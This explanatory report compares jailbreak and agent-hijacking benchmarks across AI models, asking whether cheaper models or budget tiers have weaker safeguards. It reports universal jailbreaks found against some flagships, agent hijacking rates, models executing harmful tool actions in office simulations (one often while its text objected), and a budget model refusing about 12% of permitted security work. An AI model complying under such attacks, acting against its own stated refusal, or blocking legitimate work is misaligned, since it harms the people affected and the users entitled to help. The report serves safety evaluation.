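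In the autumn, several Chinese developers began to weaken their models' hacking skills instead of relying on refusals. Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. Removing a model's refusals doesn't restore a skill it lacks, so weakening the skill could protect downloaded copies in a way that refusal training can't, although a determined owner might be able to retrain some of it. These moves followed a proposal by China's Ministry of Commerce to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. The pressure seems to have come from the government, and there is no sign that customers asked for these changes.

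### The MLCommons benchmark

A large test from October 2026 is much more favorable to V4 Pro. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. They gave the models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, both plainly and with jailbreaks, and reported results for eleven attacks. They counted an answer as unsafe if it endorsed the harmful behavior or gave practical help with it.

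Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack. Most of the increase came from the three smallest models, whose share rose by about 21 percentage points on average. That implies an average change of roughly zero for the five larger ones. V4 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Google's Gemma 4 31B gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, while the share for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose by 3.3 points.

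*aiXamine* (2026), another broad comparison, also reports good results for a Chinese developer. Four of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models scored between 98.7 and 99.5 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, slightly above Anthropic's Claude 4.5 (98.5) and well above OpenAI's GPT-5 (90.2). DeepSeek's old R1 scored 51.8, about the same as GPT-4o. In DeepSeek's own 2025 test, R1 gave unsafe answers under jailbreak almost three times as often as GPT-4o, so results can differ widely between tests even when comparing the same two unchanged models.

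### Why the tests disagree

V4 Pro answers nearly everything in one test but gets safer under attack in another, probably largely because Maple and colleagues average over many attacks, while Struppek and colleagues report the success of each one separately. A model that always gave in to one of eleven attacks and always refused under the other ten would give unsafe answers to about 9% of the attacked requests, which is less than the 11% that the eight models averaged with no attack. Yet an attacker who knew which attack worked could use only that one and succeed every time. The average reflects how a model copes with a random mix of known attacks, not how it copes with an attacker who can choose among them.

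The attacks also differ in age and origin. MLCommons takes its attacks from published work, some of it several years old, and chose the settings that worked best on three older models, including R1. Maple and colleagues note that developers may train models to reject anything that looks like a known jailbreak, which would lower the rate of unsafe responses under attack without making responses to plain requests any safer. If DeepSeek did this, it missed a public jailbreak written for its previous model.

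The kinds of harm matter too. Struppek and colleagues asked only about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, while MLCommons also covers subjects such as defamation, hate and sexual content, where models often give unsafe answers to plain requests. These are the average rates for some of the 11 categories:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe answers, asked plainly | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
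| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All 11 kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% |

Jailbreaks reduced safety most on violent crimes and weapons, the subjects on which models were safest without them. MLCommons withholds each model's results by category, partly because it can't yet give reliable margins of error for them. V4 Pro could therefore have become much less safe on weapons and still improved its overall score by becoming slightly safer on several milder subjects.

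The choice of requests also makes the baseline harder to interpret. MLCommons kept only requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models in a trial run, then favored those that most of the models handled safely. This makes sense for a jailbreak test, since a request that every model already answers can't show whether a jailbreak works. But it means 11% isn't an estimate of how often the models give unsafe answers in ordinary use.

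Chance could also explain small improvements under attack. With 264 requests, a baseline of around 11% has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Maple and colleagues checked their grading software against 859 answers that people had labeled. It flagged 37.9% of the safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. Those error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole, because even a perfect model would then have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%, and the measured rate under attack was only half that. The software was presumably more accurate on the benchmark's answers, perhaps because many were plain refusals. The published error rates therefore can't be used to correct any one model's score.

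Maple and colleagues give three possible reasons for the improvement under jailbreak attack. The model may have recognized the attack, it may have failed to understand a disguised request, or the grader may have failed to understand a disguised answer. Only recognition would count as a safeguard, and the results can't distinguish between the three. A model that is safer only because it misunderstands disguised requests is likely to become less safe as it gets more capable.

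Finally, MLCommons tests models with single messages, whereas a real attacker can keep the conversation going. In 2026, Cisco compared single-message and multi-turn attacks on 15 models, and the success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. The success rate against Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18.1% with single messages to 73.4% over several turns, while the rate against Amazon's Nova Lite fell by almost 35 points. A good score on single messages is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist attacks in a longer conversation.

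The MLCommons results are still decent evidence that V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 resist many well-known jailbreaks, which R1 did not do in 2025. But for someone worried about a deliberate attacker, the FAR.AI result matters more, because it shows that at least three attacks work and that one of them was already public.

### Filters on one side only

Filters complicate comparisons between Chinese and American models, since only the American models had them in CAISI's safeguard tests for the GLM-5.2 report.

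Suppose two models have equally good refusal training, and each answers 20% of jailbroken requests when run alone. If one also has a filter that stops nine out of ten of those answers, its rate drops to 2%. Published results would then show a tenfold difference despite the equal training. In DeepSeek's own test of R1, its filter had an effect of this size.

Anyone choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and an American company's service faces the large gap that CAISI found in biology, but that gap can't show that Z.ai trained its model less carefully. The MLCommons test compares training more fairly because all eight models were open-weight and came from the same hosting catalog. In that test, jailbreaks worsened the results of V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 no more than those of gpt-oss-120b.

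In the Kimi K3 assessment, by contrast, UK AISI and CAISI ran the American closed models with their system-level safeguards turned off, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. The most capable of them reached step 28.5 of the simulated network attack on average, compared with step 17 for Kimi K3. They could hardly have got that far if they had been refusing the work. Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop offensive hacking, but so did the refusal training of the leading American models. For this kind of task, the main protection in the American products is therefore probably the filter around the model.

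Not all high-priced American developers have strong safeguards, even when every safeguard is turned on. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, the group behind the V4 Pro test, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four American flagship models. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below about $14,000. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for less than $300, and the cheapest successful attack on Grok cost $24. Every weakness FAR.AI found was to a known class of attack for which a defense already existed.

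## Does a lower price predict weaker safeguards across providers?

Cheaper models are somewhat more likely to have weak safeguards, but the correlation is small and comes mostly from a handful of the most expensive models. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested this most directly by comparing the prices of 30 models from nine developers with how often each model carried out harmful requests.

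### Price and harmful actions in 30 models

Each model played an office assistant with 21 ordinary tools for jobs such as filtering applicants, deleting files and sending messages. A simulated user then asked for something plainly wrong, such as excluding all single mothers from a round of hiring. Bonás and colleagues wrote 108 such requests and ran them in five languages, with and without several kinds of social pressure, and under two sets of standing instructions. That made 6,480 trials per model. A trial counted as harmful only if the model used a tool to do what the user wanted, not if it merely agreed to. Another AI model judged the trials and agreed with a human on 89% of 83 sample cases.

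For the price, they combined each model's input and output rates, in dollars per million tokens:

blended price = 0.25 × input price + 0.75 × output price

They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models by price with their order by number of harmful actions. A value of −1 means that harmful actions always fall as price rises, 1 means that they always rise with price, and 0 means no link between the two orders. The result was −0.378, so more expensive models tended to take fewer harmful actions.

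The square of that number is about 0.14, which means that a model's place in the price order accounts for about 14% of the variation in the safety order. Bonás and colleagues don't give a p-value, but the usual test for *n* independent models is

*t* = *r* × √((*n* − 2) / (1 − *r*²)) = −0.378 × √(28 / 0.857) ≈ −2.16

which gives a p-value near 0.04. If price and safety had nothing to do with each other, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about 4% of the time.

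However, the correlation is suggestive at best, because the 30 models aren't independent. OpenAI and Alibaba made half of them, and models from one developer usually share training data, methods and staff. If the 30 models carry only as much information as 20 independent ones, the p-value rises to about 0.10. If they carry only as much as nine, one for each developer, it rises to about 0.3.

The price tiers show where it comes from:

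| Tier (blended price) | Models | Median rate of harmful actions | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget (up to $0.28) | 9 | 2.53% | 0.39% to 27.55% |
| Low ($0.32 to $0.98) | 7 | 6.03% | 0.08% to 42.28% |
| Mid ($1.14 to $2.28) | 8 | 4.34% | 0.05% to 45.99% |
| Premium (above $2.28) | 6 | 0.17% | 0.00% to 1.50% |

The premium models were clearly safer as a group, but there is no pattern among the cheaper ones. The cheapest tier had a lower median than the two tiers above it. Among the 24 models outside the six premium ones, the correlation calculated from the published prices and rates is only about −0.08. Excluding one end of a range weakens most correlations, but this one nearly disappears. Price was nearly useless as a guide to safety among models that cost less than about $2.30.

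Four of the six premium models came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, including all three that never took a harmful action in 6,480 trials. The "premium" effect may therefore be an effect of who made the model. (Two of the study's own authors' employers, Tropic AI and Maritaca AI, are also in the business, and Maritaca makes two of the models. Neither came out especially well, so there's no obvious sign of bias.)

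### Cheap models that behaved well

Several models do not fit the pattern. Bonás and colleagues also gave each model 110 legitimate tasks that used the same tools, to check whether it could do the work.

| Model | Blended price | Harmful actions | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.32 | 0.23% | 95 of 110 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.39 | 0.28% | 51 of 110 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | $0.98 | 0.08% | 88 of 110 |
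| Qwen3 14B | $1.14 | 45.99% | 106 of 110 |
| Qwen3 235B | $2.28 | 15.34% | 109 of 110 |
| GPT-4.1 | $6.50 | 1.50% | 107 of 110 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $9.50 | 0.00% | 110 of 110 |
| GPT-5.4 | $11.88 | 0.00% | 87 of 110 |

DeepSeek-V3.2, from the company with the worst reputation for safeguards, took harmful actions in only 0.28% of trials. But it completed fewer than half of the legitimate tasks, and a model that fails at ordinary office work will also fail at some harmful work. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, is a better counterexample to the idea that cheaper models have weaker safeguards. It cost less than DeepSeek-V3.2, took harmful actions slightly less often and completed most of the legitimate tasks. Qwen3 235B, from Alibaba, cost about seven times as much as Gemma and took harmful actions about 67 times as often.

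A low score on this test is weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks, because the requests were plain, with at most a sentence of pressure added, such as an appeal to a superior's authority. DeepSeek-V3.2 did much worse in *Who Judges the Judges?*, which included adversarial questions, and someone had posted a working jailbreak for it on social media. Its score of 0.28% on this test means that a manager who casually asks it to discriminate will rarely succeed, but someone who deliberately tries to get around its safeguards still might.

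The standing instructions affected the rate of harmful actions more than price did. Adding a few lines that told the model to weigh each request and refuse unethical ones cut the overall rate from 13.64%, under a neutral job description, to 2.76%. Those lines add a few dozen tokens to each request, so a company that deploys a cheap model can get a large part of the benefit at almost no cost. They don't help against people who run the model themselves, because those people write their own instructions.

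With the ethical instructions on, budget models also took harmful actions more often in Hindi (8.43% of trials) than in English (0.81%), while premium models stayed below 0.1% in both. About half of the budget tier's Hindi figure came from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate rose from 1.23% in English to 40.22% in Hindi. None of the differences within a tier is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The results therefore don't yet establish a pattern among cheap models in general, but they are a reason to test cheap models in the language people will use.

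Grading only a model's text would miss some of the harm. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, another budget model, took 231 harmful actions, and in 137 of those cases its text also refused or objected. A grader who saw only the text could easily have counted many of those cases as successful refusals.

### Forged authority

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, ran a smaller test of a different kind of safeguard. He gave 15 models eight scenarios in which something in an agent's context made an unauthorized request look legitimate. The scenarios came from incidents that researchers had provoked over two weeks in live AI agents with access to email, files and a command line. This threat is closer to agent hijacking than to customer misuse.

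Kodathala recorded what each test case cost to run, which avoids the problems with list prices. The cheapest model was DeepSeek V4 Pro at $0.00043 per case, and the most expensive was Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at $0.00948, about 22 times as much. V4 Pro refused three of the eight attacks and Opus 4.8 refused four. MiniMax M3, which cost almost as little as V4 Pro, refused six, the same number as Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which cost ten times as much. Only Claude Fable 5, the second most expensive model, refused all eight.

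Among the 14 models that completed every scenario, the rank correlation between cost and refusal is about 0.18. More expensive models tended to refuse slightly more, as in *Lumen-bench*, but a correlation this small among 14 models could easily be due to chance. Kodathala draws no conclusion about a correlation.

Eight scenarios are also too few to rank the models in the middle. If the eight were a random sample of such attacks, a model that refused four of them could have a true refusal rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. The scoring was strict too. Kodathala ran each scenario five times and counted a failure if the model attempted the dangerous action even once. He also wrote the paper to present his own security gateway, which looks more useful when models are less reliable. Still, the test is good evidence against buying the most expensive model and assuming it is safe.

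### Expensive models that were easy to jailbreak

Neither of those studies used the kind of jailbreaks that FAR.AI used on V4 Pro. FAR.AI's leaderboard did, but it covered only flagship models from American companies. The leaderboard's technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes a test with 1,000 jailbreaks that a program assembled at random and 500 that an expert chose. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

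The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost an average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Of the expert's 500, 385 were universal against Grok and 231 against Gemini. None of the 1,500 was universal against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* cautions that the dollar figures assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools. They measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and aren't market prices.

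The counts are probably a little low, because when Timm and colleagues checked their grading software against human labels, it missed about 24% of the real successes and wrongly counted only 2% of the failures as successes. They also didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. Neither problem comes close to explaining the gap between hundreds of universal jailbreaks and none.

Where list prices are known, the more expensive models' safeguards held up better. Output from Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 cost more than twice as much per token as output from Gemini 3.1 Pro. But with only three prices from three companies, we can't separate the effect of price from the effect of the company. Gemini 3.1 Pro also isn't cheap, since its output cost more than three times as much as V4 Pro's in April, and Google has more money to spend on safeguards than almost anyone.

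Timm and colleagues instead attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on several layers of defense, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. High prices may help pay for such work, but a company still has to decide to do it. Comparing Grok 4.5 with the older Grok 4.3 suggests that targeted work improves safeguards. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 did the same as Grok 4.3 or worse.

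How the test was built is also evidence about cheap models. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro to draft the harmful requests. They then had open-weight models rate the drafts, because proprietary models often refused even to rate them.

Other leaderboards also show that expensive models vary widely in safety and that their ranking depends on the test. Cisco tested 15 closed models, whose weights are not public, and its single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model. GPT-5.4 was among the best at 2.74%, and it took no harmful actions in *Lumen-bench*. But it has the highest attack success rate, 36%, in 0DIN's *LLM Rankings*, which scores models against exploits that researchers have validated. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a perfect record in *Lumen-bench*, but FAR.AI's expert found 231 universal jailbreaks for it. The correlation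 between price and safety could therefore differ considerably depending on which test is used.

The rankings also change quickly. In August 2026, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, by the security company F5, reported that Grok 4.5 had entered the company's leaderboard at the bottom and Claude Fable 5 at the top. Another edition of the leaderboard, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks the newer Grok 4.7 third.

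F5's leaderboard also has a column for the "cost of security", which F5 Labs' *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard* defines as the cost of running a model relative to its security score. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and Claude Fable 5.1 have practically the same security score (92.31 and 92.30), but their cost figures are 8.67 and 65.01, so a buyer could pay over seven times as much for the same security score. The leaderboard can't settle whether price predicts security in general, because F5 shows only its top ten, which leaves out both the cheap and the expensive models that scored badly.

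Free models can also do well when nobody uses a jailbreak. In a pilot, the counter-terrorism organization Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. The two that ranked safest were Anthropic's Claude, a commercial product from an expensive developer, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi that is free to download.

### What else differs between cheap and expensive models

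Price doesn't directly affect a model's answers. If cheap models are less safe, the cause is something else that sets them apart from expensive models, and the two differ in many ways.

Age is the most obvious factor in the *Lumen-bench* data. Ten of the 30 models came out before August 2025, and their median rate of harmful actions was about 20%, compared with about 0.5% for the 20 newer ones. Among Alibaba's models, the four Qwen3 models had rates from 15% to 46%, while the later Qwen3.5 models had rates from 0.25% to 2.53%. The Qwen3.5 model with the highest rate was also the cheapest Alibaba model in the test.

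One might expect age to explain the price effect, since old models are often cheap. In fact it hid part of the effect. Several of the worst old models sat in the middle of the price range, which blurred the picture. Among the 20 newer models alone, the correlation between price and harmful actions is about −0.45, a little stronger than in the full set. It still depends on the premium models, and falls to about −0.14 without them. (Splitting a small dataset in several ways after the fact is a good way to find patterns that aren't there, so none of these figures deserves much weight.)

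Size matters because small models are cheaper to run. In the MLCommons test, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers mainly for the three smallest models. In tests of agents, however, a small model can look safer than it is. Llama 3.1 8B took fewer harmful actions than the much larger Llama 3.3 70B (24% against 28%), but it completed only 22 of the 110 legitimate tasks, compared with 97 for the larger model. It probably avoided some harmful actions only because it wasn't capable of carrying them out.

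The price of an open-weight model is often weak evidence about its developer, because any company can host the model and set its own price. Of the 30 models in *Lumen-bench*, 21 were open-weight. A model's refusal training is the same whatever a host charges, so a correlation between price and refusals can't show whether competition has weakened the hosts' own filters and monitoring.

Providers also differ in their use of filters. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026), a study of 82 models from 24 providers, counted requests blocked by the provider as refusals by the model. That's reasonable for describing what customers get, but it doesn't separate refusal training from filtering. If filters are more common on expensive services, price will predict safety even when refusal training is equally good everywhere.

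The effects of country and price are easy to confuse, because the best-known low-cost developers are Chinese and the best-known expensive ones are American. In *Lumen-bench*, a developer's country was a poor predictor of how safe its models were. The Chinese models included some of the safest (MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2) and the three least safe, all Qwen3 models. The next least safe were American models from Meta.

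The developer probably matters more than any of these, though the evidence for that is less direct. Safeguards depend on a company's methods, its priorities and how long it has worked on safeguards, and these tend to carry over from one model to the next. Two successive versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagships withstood FAR.AI's attacks, while two versions of xAI's failed. But knowing the developer isn't enough to predict how well a model will resist attack. Helm and colleagues found that the average for a provider's other models was a weaker predictor of how easy a model would be to jailbreak than a method using the model's answers to just five test prompts and data on how other models had responded to them.

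The same method was good at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models with just 50 prompts, about 98% fewer than the full test. A buyer may therefore not need to guess a cheap model's safety from its price, if someone has already tested enough other models for comparison.

Finally, a model can behave very differently depending on its settings. Cisco found that turning on reasoning in xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by about 45 percentage points. Customers pay for the extra tokens that reasoning uses, so a customer who turned it off to save money would probably also get a less safe model. This is one of the few cases in which spending less is plainly connected to weaker safeguards, but a comparison by list price would miss it because both settings belong to the same model.

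### A study that could separate them

Nobody has yet designed a test to separate all of these factors, and adding more models from the same developers wouldn't help much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as strong as the one in *Lumen-bench*, at the usual 5% threshold, a study would need roughly

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh(0.378))² + 3 ≈ 53

independent observations. If developers are the independent units, that means 53 developers. *Lumen-bench* had nine, and even the 82 models of Helm and colleagues came from only 24 providers.

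A more practical approach is to compare hosts that sell the same model at different prices. Researchers could pick a few popular open-weight models and use ordinary customer accounts to buy access to each one from a dozen or more hosts. They would send every host the same harmful requests in the same week, with and without jailbreaks, using the same settings and instructions. They would also send the requests to an unfiltered copy of each model on their own servers. Since the developer, size, age and country would be identical, any large gap between a host's answers and the unfiltered copy's would have to come from the host.

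Researchers comparing hosts' safeguards would have to use ordinary questions to check whether each host runs a compressed version of the model. Some hosts do this to save computing, and it can change the model's answers. The researchers would also need to include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because otherwise a host that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

This design can't test refusal training, which comes from the developer. For that, the researchers would need models from as many developers as possible, including cheap and expensive ones of about the same age and ability. They could then estimate something like

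log-odds of a harmful answer = developer + request + *β* × log(price) + *γ* × release date + *δ* × capability

where *β* is the effect of price once the other factors are accounted for. The developer term allows for the possibility that one company's models are all unusually safe or unsafe. Capability stands in for size, since most closed developers don't publish how large their models are. The weakness of this approach is that *β* then depends mainly on price differences between one company's own models, and a flagship differs from a budget model in more than price.

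Filters would have to be off for every model. Turning them off in closed models requires the developer's cooperation, but the Kimi K3 assessment shows that this is possible, at least for governments.

Even a precise value of *β* wouldn't prove that low prices cause weak safeguards. A company's carelessness might explain both. Testing one service repeatedly while its price changed and its model stayed the same would give stronger evidence. DeepSeek's price changes in 2026 would have been a good opportunity to do this. If a provider's filters got weaker soon after a price cut and its competitors' filters did not, price would be a much more plausible cause than it is now.

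## Are a company's budget models less safe than its flagships?

In most tests, budget models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI refuse harmful requests about as reliably as larger models from the same company. Differences are clearer in other safeguards. Anthropic's newest budget model is easier to hijack than its flagship, and the company has sold small models with lighter protection because it judged them less able to help someone cause a catastrophe.

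Comparing models from the same company largely separates the effect of price from that of the developer. Anthropic's small and large models, Haiku and Opus, have the same usage policy, but in April output from Haiku 4.5 cost a fifth as much as output from Opus 4.7. They also differ in size and ability, so a safety gap wouldn't prove that the company had saved money on safeguards.

### Anthropic's small and large models

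In a model report dated October 2, Anthropic (2026) compares Haiku 5.5, its newest small model, with the flagship Opus 5.5. The testers gave each model 61 coding requests that break the company's rules, such as writing malware, ten times each. They also gave both models 112 harmful tasks to carry out on a computer, such as collecting people's data without permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the earlier Haiku 4.5 similarly compares that model with the larger Sonnet 4.5.

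| Test or safeguard | Models compared | Budget model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 | 84.3% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer tasks refused | Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 | 82.6% | 79.5% |
| Agent hijacked within 15 attempts | Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Filters for chemical and biological misuse | Haiku 5.5, Opus 5.5 | Same as the older Opus 5 | Broader |
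| Plain harmful requests handled safely | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 99.38% | 99.29% |
| Harmless requests on sensitive topics refused | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Permitted security tasks completed | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 97.5% |
| Safety standard at release | Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-2 | ASL-3 (stricter) |

The budget models refused slightly more often than the larger ones. Haiku 5.5 refused the equivalent of two more of the 61 coding requests than Opus 5.5 did. Refusal rates also don't rise or fall steadily across the range. Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic sells as a cheaper complement to Opus 5.5, refused 85.2% of the coding requests and 79.5% of the computer tasks. Mythos 5.1, another of the larger models, refused the most (88.5% and 87.5%). Anthropic ran these tests on its own products, but it has little reason to make its flagship look worse than its small model.

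Haiku 5.5 is clearly worse than Anthropic's most advanced models at resisting agent hijacking. Most of its remaining weakness is in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 24.4% of the time in those tasks, compared with 0.2% in coding. This is a concern because Anthropic recommends the model for browser use. In a second test, an automated attacker succeeded in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts against Haiku 5.5, about the same as against the most advanced models. But the security company Gray Swan had trained that attacker on older Claude models, so it may have been poorly suited to attacking the new ones.

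Haiku 4.5 had a different problem: it refused legitimate work. Anthropic's standing instructions to prevent misuse raised its refusals of malicious coding requests from 69.4% to 99.2%, but the model then also refused about 12% of permitted security requests, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. With the same instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused 95.5% of the malicious requests and none of the permitted ones. The budget model was therefore worse at telling an attacker from a security tester, although its refusals alone make it look safer. Haiku 5.5 has mostly overcome this problem, and helped with 98.9% of permitted requests in the newer test.

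### Google's and OpenAI's models

Tests by outsiders found a similar pattern for Google. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a large set of safety tests from Beijing, asked models about six kinds of harm, including privacy violations, crime and hate. It asked each question directly and with five public jailbreaks, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The published percentages imply 300 direct questions and 1,500 jailbroken ones per model. A separate test gave the models dangerous instructions for a robot.

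| Model | Unsafe answers, asked directly | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Dangerous robot instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (budget) | 0.00% | 0.07% | 69.41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (larger) | 2.00% | 0.27% | 64.53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (budget) | 3.33% | 1.73% | 11.75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (flagship) | 2.33% | 3.53% | 58.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (older budget) | 4.33% | 33.07% | 12.72% |

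Both current budget models did slightly better than their larger counterparts under jailbreaks. The budget Claude model gave one unsafe answer and the larger one gave four, a difference too small to mean anything. For Gemini 3, the counts were about 26 for the budget model and 53 for the larger one. That gap is harder to attribute to chance, although the same questions recur in all five jailbreaks. Gemini 3 Flash also did a little better than Gemini 3 Pro on a second set of industry-specific questions (2.50% against 3.58%).

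Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, gave unsafe answers to a third of the jailbroken questions. Tong and colleagues did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it is unclear whether Google's whole 2.5 generation was weak or only its cheap model. Gemini 3 Flash's rate was about 19 times lower than its predecessor's and less than two percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro's. The unsafe answer rate therefore differed far more between generations of Flash than between the two Gemini 3 tiers.

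Low rates in this test are only weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. Like the MLCommons test, it uses well-known jailbreaks. Sonnet 4.5 gave unsafe answers less often with them than without them, which suggests that it recognized them. FAR.AI's much harder search for universal jailbreaks covered only flagships, so it can't show whether budget models would have resisted equally well.

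The robot test gives the opposite result for Claude, with Haiku 4.5 following more dangerous instructions than any of the other 21 models. For Gemini 3, the budget model's safety lead over the flagship is much larger on this test. But Gemini 3 Flash's low rate of dangerous actions could mean either that it recognized the danger or just that it produced fewer workable plans.

OpenAI's cheaper older models were also about as safe as its more expensive ones. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with 630 questions about 76 types of crime, and used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Under most attacks, GPT-4o mini, a budget model from 2024, gave slightly less harmful answers than GPT-4o. o3-mini did about as well as the more expensive o1, and the two were the most robust OpenAI models in the test. These differences mattered little against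 automated jailbreak searches, which pushed almost every OpenAI and Google model above 4.5 in every category of crime.

### Recognizing disguised harm

One good reason to expect small models to be less safe is that they may not notice when a request is harmful. Malware is easy to recognize when someone asks for it by name, but harder when the user spreads the request over several innocent-looking messages, because the model has to keep track of where the conversation is going.

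Anthropic tested two of its low-cost models, Haiku 3.5 and Haiku 4.5, in conversations of up to 15 turns on subjects such as biological weapons and romance scams. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any. In some conversations, the user began with a legitimate-sounding scientific purpose and gradually moved away from it. Haiku 4.5 detected the change, but Haiku 3.5 more often kept responding as if the original purpose still applied.

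Both are small models, so this result supports the idea that understanding helps a model refuse, but not that a small model must understand too little. Haiku 4.5's results were largely similar to those of the larger Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that the rate of successful hijacking within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% for Haiku 5.5. Most of the old weakness was therefore avoidable in a budget model, although Haiku 5.5 may be larger. Limited understanding could be a more serious problem for the smallest open-weight models, which accounted for most of the harm that jailbreaks did in the MLCommons test.

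### Reusing a flagship's safety training

A company can reuse its flagship's example refusals, grading rules and tests for a small model, as OpenAI presumably did for GPT-5 mini. It can also train the small model on the flagship's answers, a form of distillation. Either method could give a cheap model better safeguards than its own sales would pay for.

The results fit this explanation. At Anthropic and Google, budget models improved greatly with a new generation and came close to the larger models. Haiku 4.5 refused 58.9% of the harmful computer tasks in Anthropic's test, while Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6%, about three points more than Opus 5.5. If each model's safeguards depended on the revenue it brought in, the gaps between tiers would probably be wider.

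Older evidence also suggests that the developer matters more than model size. Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) used *SAGE*, a testing framework from Microsoft, to run 6,300 conversations in which a simulated user tried to draw harmful content from seven models. Safety showed no apparent trend with size, from Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) up to GPT-4o. It differed between developers' model families, which the researchers attribute to how much each developer prioritizes safety.

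This evidence does not prove that budget models inherit their refusals. Haiku 5.5's training data included material generated by other models, but Anthropic's description is too general to tell whether that material included refusals. A company could also get similar results by paying for separate safety training for each model.

### Filters that depend on ability

A budget model may also have weaker safeguards by design. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, bases a model's protections on what tests show it can do. Higher AI Safety Levels (ASLs) under the policy require stricter safeguards against misuse and stricter security around the model.

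Anthropic released its budget model Haiku 4.5, for example, under ASL-2, while Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were released under ASL-3. It chose ASL-2 because Haiku 4.5 performed about as well as Sonnet 4, an older ASL-2 model, on automated tests of biology and autonomy used to check that it did not need ASL-3. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* attributes the decision to the model's limited ability to help produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

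That announcement also calls Haiku 4.5 the company's safest model yet, by an automated measure of how often a model misbehaves. There is no contradiction between being the safest model and having the looser standard, because the first is about how the model behaves and the second about how much damage it could do. Roughly, for a single harmful request,

risk = chance that the model answers × usefulness of the answer

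Suppose a weak model answers half of all harmful requests, with a usefulness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its risk is 0.05. A strong model that answers only 10% of them, with a usefulness of 0.8, has a risk of 0.08. The strong model is riskier even though it refuses far more often, so it makes sense to give it the better filter. (The formula leaves out the number of requests, and a cheap model lets an attacker make more of them for the same money.)

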